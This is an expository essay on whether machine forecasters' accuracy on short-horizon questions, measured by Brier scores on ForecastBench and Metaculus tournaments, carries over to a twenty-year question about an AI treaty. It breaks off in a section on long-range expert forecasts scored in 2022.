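# Why short-horizon forecasting accuracy may not transfer to unprecedented strategic questions

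## How forecasts are scored, and the argument from a good score to good advice

A probability forecast assigns a number to a possible future event, such as a 70% chance that two governments will sign a trade agreement by the end of June. Once the outcome is known, anyone who recorded the forecast can grade it. Grades from many questions form a track record, and both people and language models now have such records.

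Suppose a head of government is considering an international treaty to restrict the most capable AI systems and consults a machine forecaster, meaning a language model, or a system built around several, that researches a question and states a probability. The forecaster has an excellent Brier score, the usual measure of error for such forecasts. The leader asks whether the treaty would hold for twenty years, and the forecaster gives a probability of 67%. Nearly all the questions behind its score resolved (received a settled answer) within weeks or months, and none concerned a treaty on AI. To act on the 67%, the leader has to rely on transfer, which means that the forecaster's accuracy carries over from the questions used to measure it to questions of another kind.

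### Where the scores come from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the most to develop the practice of scoring political forecasts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, on subjects ranging from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recount in *Forecasting Tournaments*. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book found accuracy fell for more distant events. They add that it did not show experts do no better than chance, although popular accounts claimed it did, and that it had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

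Tetlock's experts had answered anonymously, with no prize for being right. The US intelligence community wanted to know how good forecasting could get when people tried to win. From 2011 to 2015, its research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed on questions that the agency chose. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin, drawing on more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Each year the project grouped its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. They were the first superforecasters, a word that now covers anyone selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving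 the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) that the project's methods let intelligent lay people forecast 30% more accurately than professional analysts, some of whom had classified information.

### The Brier score

IARPA graded the teams with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had published in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes/no question, let f be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

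score = (f − o)²

and the forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions. Someone who says 75% scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. A perfect record scores 0, the worst possible record scores 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) use this form in *ForecastBench*, the paper behind the public benchmark of the same name for machine forecasters. The intelligence tournament added up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles every figure, so that the scale ran to 2. Its published scores need halving before anyone sets them beside a machine's.

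The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Aldous (2021) gives the algebra in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. Say a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and announces q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the event, which the forecaster cannot control. The other term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 90% to sound decisive. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Scoring by the distance from the outcome, without squaring it, is not strictly proper. Under that rule, the forecaster who believes 70% does best by announcing 100%, which cuts the expected error from 0.42 to 0.30.

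Honest forecasts are best, though, only for someone who wants a low average score. A contestant who cares only about finishing first in a large field may do better by exaggerating their confidence, since a gamble that usually fails can still produce the winning score.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by different routes. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into parts:

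Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes it as the score of a forecaster who knows the base rate, the share of events that happen, and states it every time. If the base rate is b, uncertainty is b(1 − b). The other two parts, miscalibration and discrimination, reflect the forecaster's performance and are calculated by grouping forecasts that share a stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. It is zero if, for example, events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and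 the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that will not.

Take 100 questions on which 10 events happen, and four ways of answering them.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% on every question | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
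| 5% on 80 questions (4 happen), 30% on 20 (6 happen) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1% on the same 80 questions, 60% on the same 20 | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.099 |

A forecaster who knows only the base rate and answers 10% to every question still scores 0.09. The forecaster in the last row sorts the questions exactly as well as the one in the row above, but overstates the differences between them and scores worse than the forecaster who always answers 10%.

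A Brier score means little without the question set that produced it. On some sets, 0.08 is a very good score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, when the best model scored 0.101. By July 2026 the leading models had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the 100 questions in the table, however, 0.08 beats a rote answer by only 0.01. On a set where half the events happen, the rote answer scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores 0.15 beats it by 0.10, which is ten times as much.

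Tournament organisers know this. IARPA chose questions on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*), which excluded most of the very easy ones. Researchers also compare forecasters on the same questions, or adjust each score for how well others did on that question.

The split into calibration and discrimination has a weakness when a question set mixes topics. Unlike the base rate of rainy days, the base rate of "yes" across coups, share prices and epidemics depends on how the questions were worded. If "Will Assad remain president?" becomes "Will Assad leave office?" and the forecast is changed to match, the Brier score stays the same, but the base rate changes and the other components can change too. Merkle and Hartman handle this by averaging over the possible ways of labelling the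 outcomes. A claim that a machine is "well calibrated" over a mixed set is therefore less informative than the same claim about a rain forecaster.

### What an average can hide

Every Brier score is an average over a sample of questions, and the leader is asking about one question. Imagine a set in which 5% of the questions are novel, in that nothing much like them has come up before. A machine scores 0.40 on those and about 0.063 on the rest. Its overall score is

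0.95 × 0.063 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.08

which is the superforecasters' figure. Yet 0.40 is far worse than the 0.25 that the machine would get by saying 50% every time. One way to earn it is to claim 90% confidence and be right on barely half the questions. The overall score would scarcely register a cure, either: if the machine answered 50% to every novel question from then on, its average would improve from 0.08 to about 0.073.

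Poor forecasting on novel questions can be detected only if someone labels those questions before the answers are known, and if there are enough of them. ForecastBench gives its human forecasters sets of 200 questions. If 5% are novel, that is ten questions, hardly enough to tell a score of 0.40 from one of 0.25. The novel share may be even smaller, because many ForecastBench questions come from templates filled in from databases, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters can base their answers to such questions on a long series of past values. If a set contains nothing like a twenty-year AI treaty, the average score, however low, doesn't measure skill at forecasting such treaties.

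### The argument for transfer

The inference from the machine's score to its advice on the treaty needs four premises.

1. The score reflects skill, and not luck or copying.
2. The skill is general, and does not belong only to the topics and formats on which someone measured it.
3. The new question resembles the scored ones in the respects that affect accuracy.
4. The probability answers what the leader needs to know.

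The argument from a good score to good advice needs all of these steps. A machine could have general forecasting skill and still mislead a leader whose question differs in an important way from the scored ones, or who needs something other than a probability.

There is good evidence that human forecasters' accuracy reflects skill. If accuracy were mostly luck, forecasters' ranking on one batch of questions would barely predict their ranking on the next. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, using 743 forecasters and 199 questions from the first two years of the tournament. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, then tracked both groups through the remaining questions. The gap in accuracy lasted the full two years and averaged more than half a standard deviation. Kokotajlo reports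 that accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

Some of that persistence came about because the project put its best forecasters in teams together, and forecasters in teams did better than those who worked alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the paper that describes the strategy, concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

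Luck affects the top of a long ranking more than the middle. Aldous simulated a contest of 100 questions among 300 forecasters whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate few gave almost identical answers and so got almost identical scores, while some of the many less accurate forecasters scored better because their errors happened to lean toward what occurred. The simulation exaggerates the effect because it makes every contestant's errors independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and make similar errors. The effect is also weaker when no contestant is close to perfect. But a leader who picks the first-place machine out of hundreds of entries is still choosing partly on luck. Staying near the top over many rounds is better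 evidence of accuracy.

Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, where the price already sums up what traders believe. A machine can therefore score well by repeating the price, a problem that hardly arose in the human studies. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received and found that none clearly beat those prices, after allowing for the number of tests. Repeating a good price is sensible, but no market exists on whether an unsigned treaty will last twenty years. Answers can also leak to a model when developers test it on questions that have already resolved. For that reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field, treats several published claims of superforecaster-level accuracy as inconclusive.

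### How general the skill is

The best argument that forecasting skill transfers starts from the traits good forecasters share. They are open to evidence against their own views, they revise their forecasts often, and their stated confidence matches their results. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, whom psychologists often hold up as the model of good judgment. These traits don't seem specific to the topics being forecast, such as North Korea or Greek debt.

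The project gave randomly chosen volunteers a training module in probability that took about an hour to read. It covered looking for comparable past cases, averaging several estimates and watching for wishful thinking. Volunteers who received the module were roughly 10% more accurate than those who didn't, and the benefit appeared in all four years. Since the module taught methods and no facts about world politics, its effect also suggests that part of forecasting skill is a way of thinking that people could apply to other questions.

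In one direct test, Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions by answer format, region and how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, then gave superforecasters laboratory tasks that tested whether their judgments were consistent, discriminating and logically coherent. The superforecasters tied or beat both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience.

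These results show that forecasting skill generalizes considerably, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The tournament's questions stayed open for 109 days on average and never for more than 418, so "long" in the comparison by duration meant about a year. The laboratory tasks measured qualities that correlate with accuracy, but nobody has shown that coherent judgments about small problems lead to accurate ones about distant events. The traits associated with good forecasters also correlate only modestly with accuracy. The correlation was 0.10 for the questionnaire on open-minded thinking and 0.22 for both intelligence and political knowledge. Political knowledge is also the part of the skill least likely to transfer to unprecedented questions.

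Calibration may also depend on feedback. The volunteers saw new scores whenever a question closed and could use them to adjust their confidence. Forecasters answering twenty-year questions would not get that feedback until several terms of office had passed.

All of this evidence is also about people. People who are accurate on one type of question tend to be accurate on others, perhaps because they rely on the same intelligence and habits for both. A machine that learned to forecast from thousands of resolved short-range questions may have quite a different mix of abilities, and only tests on machines can settle whether its skill is as broad.

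### Whether the new question is like the old ones

Nothing in the tournaments closely resembled a treaty on AI. Those who think forecasting accuracy transfers to such questions reply that novelty is a matter of degree, since every event is unique under some description. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues present the tournament as proof that people can forecast unique events, such as a particular leader's fall, with surprising accuracy. Kokotajlo adds that people often dismiss the past as a guide because the world is changing so fast, and that they are often wrong. A forecaster could start with the survival rates of arms-control agreements and adjust them for the AI treaty.

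When trained forecasters labelled the principles they had used in explaining a forecast, only the use of comparison classes, or similar past cases, was associated with significantly better accuracy. If much of their advantage comes from this, it should shrink as similar cases run out. Among the defenders, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues allow that findings in one domain may not carry over to others. Kokotajlo thinks the good habits look like general truth-finding skills, but grants that the data provide no direct evidence about events in advanced AI.

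The treaty question's length alone makes it a different sort of question, because a Brier score from short questions barely reflects the errors that decide a long one. Suppose the treaty's chance of collapse is a steady 2% a year. Its chance of lasting twenty years is then 0.98²⁰, or 67%, which is the machine's answer. At 5% a year, the chance drops to 36%. On a set of one-year questions, a forecaster who said 5% when the truth was 2% would incur an expected penalty of (0.05 − 0.02)², or 0.0009, which is too small to distinguish from noise in any tournament. Over twenty years, the same error would lead the forecaster to predict that the treaty will probably fail when it will probably last.

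*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the proven method for selecting accurate forecasters, which starts with thousands of forecasters, gives them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeps the top 2%. Nobody can use this method to select people or machines for accuracy at twenty years, because the first selection would take twenty years.

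### Whether a probability is what the leader needs

The leader probably wants to know whether to sign the treaty and what to put in it, as well as whether it will last. Those decisions call for an estimate of how much each choice would change the outcome. The tournament included some conditional questions. In one, forecasters estimated the probability of another North Korean nuclear test if a United Nations sanctions committee added names to its list, and the probability if it did not. Even a perfect pair of answers would not measure the effect of the sanctions. The committee might add names because its members had seen preparations for a test, and the two probabilities would then differ even if the sanctions changed nothing.

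The Brier score also penalizes errors in both directions equally. A forecast of 20% for an event that happens receives the same penalty as a forecast of 80% for one that doesn't. But a leader who trusts a treaty that then fails may lose far more than one who passes up a treaty that would have held. Another team in the intelligence tournament proposed replacing the Brier score with a measure that would show decision-makers the rate of false alarms, so they could weigh the two kinds of error by the harm each would cause them.

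The machine's 67% also has to be the probability of something definite. Tournament designers word their questions precisely so that anyone can check the outcome. For example, an outbreak of bird flu in China counted as "significant" only if it caused at least 20 infections and five casualties. "The treaty holds" has no such definition. It could mean that no party formally withdraws, that no party cheats, or that the treaty slows the development it was meant to slow. Formal withdrawal is the easiest of these to score, but it may be what a leader cares about least.

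## Machine forecasters on questions that resolve within months

Since 2024, machine forecasters have been tested on questions that nobody could answer when the forecasts were made. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, and from tournaments run by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The Metaculus tournaments compare machines with the platform's best human forecasters. In both, the top machines drew roughly level with the top humans during 2026. The conclusions that the leader with a treaty to sign can draw from this depend on which questions the machines answered and how they answered them.

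### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates from public sources such as the conflict database ACLED, the US Federal Reserve's economic database FRED, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. The institute's examples from September 2025 include whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period ending in December than its recent monthly average, and whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher a year later.

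The other 250 are market questions, which the institute takes from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the same round, these included whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Each question has a current crowd estimate, which people call the market price even on platforms without trading.

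Entrants appear on one of two main leaderboards. The baseline board is for models working alone, with no search tools and no market price. On the tournament board, developers may add whatever they like, and the institute supplies the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. For example, the top system in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on each, and discards what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces the final number.

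Raw Brier scores can't rank these entrants fairly, because they have not all answered the same questions. The superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, before most of today's models existed. The institute therefore subtracts from each squared error an estimate of how hard the question was:

adjusted score = (f − o)² − difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due. If the price is 60%, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, which is negative because the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute fits a statistical model that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. A question counts as hard if forecasters who do well elsewhere did badly on it. The institute then adds the average difficulty back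 in to return the scores to the Brier scale. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute made a new figure, the Brier Index, the main number on its leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

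Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The Brier Index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Answering 50% to every question scores 50%, and perfect forecasts score 100%. The best models at the time had a Brier score of 0.103, which gives an index of 67.9%. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%.

An index of 67.9% is the score a forecaster would get by giving a probability of 67.9% to every event that goes on to happen and 32.1% to every event that doesn't. It does not mean that the model was right 67.9% of the time.

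Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. A reader questioned this, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated confidence. The institute says the ranking is unaffected. It averages the squared errors before taking the square root, so the forecaster with the lowest Brier score still has the highest index.

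The index also changes over time. On market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that the institute adds back, which had risen by 37% as the pool of resolved questions got harder. Brier Index scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same date.

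### The parity finding of July 2026

In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend in the best models' scores and projected that the models would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% interval beginning in April 2026. Four months later, it reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard.

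The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 14% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they conclude that accuracy differs. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute gives that result particular weight because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

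Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and this comparison has little human data. By Dominus's count, 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. Of their 90 market questions, 57 had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 make up half of the superforecasters' overall score. The 95% interval for their advantage over the market price on those questions runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354 Brier points. That range is wider than the 0.02 gap between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025, so a real difference of that size on market questions could easily go undetected.

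The institute's first caveat is the age of the human forecasts, and it says the statistical link from 2024 grows less reliable with time. It also says its results are more consistent with parity than with machines being ahead. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment, the company that employs many of the superforecasters, disputes the comparison. It sells human forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its July 2026 reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had found that teams beat individuals. Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, puts the average at about eight forecasters per question, whereas even a basic client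 job has 16 or more.

Those conditions probably did make the humans less accurate, but the comparison also favored them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Cassi's system combines several models, which reduces the humans' advantage.

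### Same questions, same days: FutureEval

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, humans and machines answer the same questions in the same week, so comparing them doesn't require extrapolating from 2024. *FutureEval Spring Results*, by Ben Wilson of Metaculus, describes the spring 2026 round. Between January and April, 173 bots, as Metaculus calls machine forecasters, competed on 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their record on its platform and the clarity of their reasoning, answered 99 of those questions.

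A little over half the questions were yes/no, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Others required a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or a choice from a list, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record.

Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the professionals did not answer and put the top ten on a team, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions both groups answered. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see what the professionals had said, so they could not copy anyone in the contest.

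To compare the teams, Metaculus looks at the probability that each gave to the outcome that occurred:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 75%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The figures for the first five rounds come from the spring analysis, and the figure for the last round comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

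| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

In Q2 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. In spring 2026, the difference was about 1%. The spring interval is narrow enough to rule out a lead as large as the one in 2025, which makes this better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides. The summer gap of 0.26 has a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly six points either side, so the change from −1.25 to −0.26 could be entirely noise.

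The team scores understate the edge that individual professionals kept. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of ten did so in the summer. Results also depended heavily on which bots were used. A summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a leader who consulted an average bot would have done much worse than one who consulted the best.

Metaculus also enters its own bots, all with the same prompt. It instructs them to write down what would happen if nothing changed, then give that outcome extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits these tournaments, in which 67% of the spring's yes/no questions resolved "no", and the best bot with that prompt came 18th. Over twenty years, giving the status quo extra weight could be a serious mistake, because small yearly chances of change add up.

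The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and poses new topical questions each week over a season of about four months. De Neufville (2026), who works with the company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a Preseen system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held first place and four other places in the top ten. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he now thinks they are close. He compares the Cup placings to exhibition results, though, and does not treat them as proof of equality. Metaculus lists the autumn Cup as running until 1 January 2027, so its final placings are not yet known.

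### Looking up the answer

Good Judgment's broader complaint is that dataset questions favour machines, which can work through long data series quickly, and that many market questions are effectively dataset questions too. It points to two examples that the institute itself had cited, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could largely answer the first with a sports database and the second with climate records. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the developers of a rival system, makes a similar complaint, citing ForecastBench questions on chess players' ratings and Metaculus questions on podcast rankings.

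The results partly fit this account. By July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions. In the spring FutureEval round, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.51 on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Wilson warns against reading much into that split, since there were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions.

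Early results on the preliminary board also call for caution. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 and that three had slipped back by April. But the institute says its analysis of the board's stability suggests that the early rankings are robust. Good Judgment adds that the data sources behind the questions are now public, so developers can prepare for the questions in a way that the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

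Good Judgment's case has weakened since its July reply, which cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals led the machines "by a large margin". Metaculus later published its spring and summer FutureEval results, which show a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The questions were written by people and covered politics, law and technology as well as prices and temperatures.

De Neufville also doubts that looking things up is a lesser skill than judgment. He argues that human forecasters often fall back on judgment because the full analysis would take too long. A machine can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in the electoral board's Amharic documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

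A machine could use that ability to work out in an afternoon how long every past arms-control agreement lasted and why it ended. This would give a better base rate for the treaty than most advisers could produce. But a high score on questions with good records is weak evidence that the machine would adjust that base rate well for AI.

### Copying the market

A machine can do well on market questions even more simply, by repeating the price it receives. In October 2025 the institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts on the tournament board had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. GPT-4.5 was then the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

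Dominus calculated that the price shown to entrants had a Brier score of 0.084 on 3,175 resolved questions. The institute has published scores of 0.081 and 0.086 for superforecasters on a different mix of questions. Judged by Brier score alone, a program that only repeated the price would therefore look as accurate as a superforecaster.

Dominus's remedy is to mark on the leaderboard the score that pure copying would get. In August 2026 that score was 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions, and 204 of the 273 entries on the board scored at or below it. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above it.

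After correcting for the few entrants that would look successful by luck in so many tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 clearly beat the price. By the same standard, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) stood out. Dominus thinks the uncorrected figures deserve some weight, because the institute and Good Judgment had singled out those two before he ran the tests. That seems right, and it leaves a moderately strong case that Cassi's system adds information beyond the price, though there is no such case for the great majority of entrants.

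The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without it. Across 30 runs, including the price typically raised the Brier Index by about 16 points. Without the price, the models' median score was 51.5, barely above the 50 that anyone gets by answering 50% to every question. With it, the median was 68.1, which is still lower than the models would have scored by giving the price itself as their forecast.

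The leader's treaty question has no market, so it resembles the runs in which the models weren't given a price. A machine that forecasts by staying near the market price has no starting point on such a question, and the score it earned with that method measured the traders' skill. The comparison puts the best systems at a disadvantage, because the models in those runs had no search tools and Cassi's system has many. But nobody has published results for Cassi's system both with and without market prices, so its accuracy on market questions when it can't see the price is unknown.

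A forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it, since two good forecasters with the same news will often agree. Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble the price. The superforecasters' forecasts weren't independent of the price either. They saw it on all 90 of their market questions, and one explained a forecast by writing that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

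Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test that compared a machine forecaster with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the machine only matched the market, and its written reasoning cited market trackers as a main source. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 100% forecast improves on the Brier score of a 92% forecast by only 0.0064, and it gets the worst possible score when wrong. The test was also a backtest on decisions already made, so the answers could have leaked to the machine, a risk the newspaper tried to control.

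Steady trading profits would be better evidence that machines have independent skill, because earning them requires finding prices that are wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting one founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to beat the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are the founders' own accounts, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

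The institute disclosed the copying problem before its critics took it up. Its scoring ranks a forecaster above the market only if the forecaster outperforms it, which copying alone cannot achieve. The institute also points to the baseline board, where models have no price to copy and market-question scores were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year in 2025, more than twice as fast as on the tournament board. That is good evidence that the models' own forecasting ability was growing, though from a low level.

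When Dominus asked about the difference between the boards, the institute explained that tournament entrants can search for the latest price, so that is the right standard for them. It also said it plans to retire the baseline board, the only public ranking of how models forecast market questions without being given a price. That ranking is the closest ForecastBench comes to the leader's situation.

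Marking on the leaderboard the score that copying the price would earn would not change anyone's rank. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint on the same data, explains that subtracting the price's score on a question takes the same amount from everyone who answered it. But readers could then see how much of a score came from the forecaster rather than from copying the price.

Half the market questions in Dominus's data had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd considered them nearly settled. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. This is somewhat encouraging for uncertain questions like the treaty, but the average forecaster still did worse than the market on most such questions, and even a price near 50% indicates that informed people disagree.

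### Experts and machines on American politics

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, provides a comparison closer to a leader's concerns. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives forecasts of US political events from three machine forecasters (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) and the Metaculus community. For six of the events, it also gives forecasts from the experts Bright Line Watch surveys, including a version adjusted for the experts' tendency to be too pessimistic.

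The group has published the forecasts without accuracy scores, so there is no winner yet. Even once all the outcomes are known, six events will be far too few to distinguish skill from luck. Some forecasters also had eight weeks more news than others, because Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts answered up to 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. The record will be more useful for its reasoning, since each company supplied a written explanation with its probabilities. Political scientists can check whether those explanations are sound, which isn't necessary for computing a Brier score.

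### Which questions and horizons the scores cover

| Source of the score | Questions | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | Yes/no: whether a published figure will rise or pass a level, or a record will stand | From a week to ten years as asked; the resolved ones are mostly short |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Yes/no: politics, conflict, health, technology, sport, usually with a price supplied | From weeks to years as asked; 57 of the superforecasters' 90 resolved within about two years |
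| FutureEval | Yes/no, numeric and multiple choice: business, elections, law, AI, climate and others | Less than five months in spring 2026 |
| Metaculus Cup | Topical questions, new each week | Mostly within a season of about four months |

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but its superforecasters answered in July 2024, so all scores comparing them with machines so far cover horizons of less than two and a half years. Good Judgment notes that the resolved questions skew toward the shortest horizons and toward questions generated from datasets.

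Some of the questions are about AI, but they concern events with a date and a public record. In the spring FutureEval round, for example, forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would file for a share sale and whether the US government would still list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May. None of the scores in the table measures whether a machine can estimate a policy's effects. ForecastBench also has only yes/no questions, so forecasters cannot give a range of outcomes.

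The scores also leave out questions that nobody could settle. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 spring questions, about one in eleven, although its staff had written them to resolve within months.

The long-range questions that have been scored are an unrepresentative sample. A question about whether a human will land on Mars by 2030 can resolve "yes" as soon as someone lands, but it can resolve "no" only when the deadline passes. Until their deadlines pass, the only questions of this kind that can be scored are those where the event has already happened.

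## Expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997, checked in 2022

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of experts what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those deadlines passed in 2022. The questions were a side part of the project behind *Expert Political Judgment*, which mostly asked about the next one to five years. Tetlock and colleagues then scored the answers in the study of slow-moving variables that also corrected popular accounts of the book. Few tests of political forecasting cover a period closer to the twenty years that the leader's treaty would have to last.

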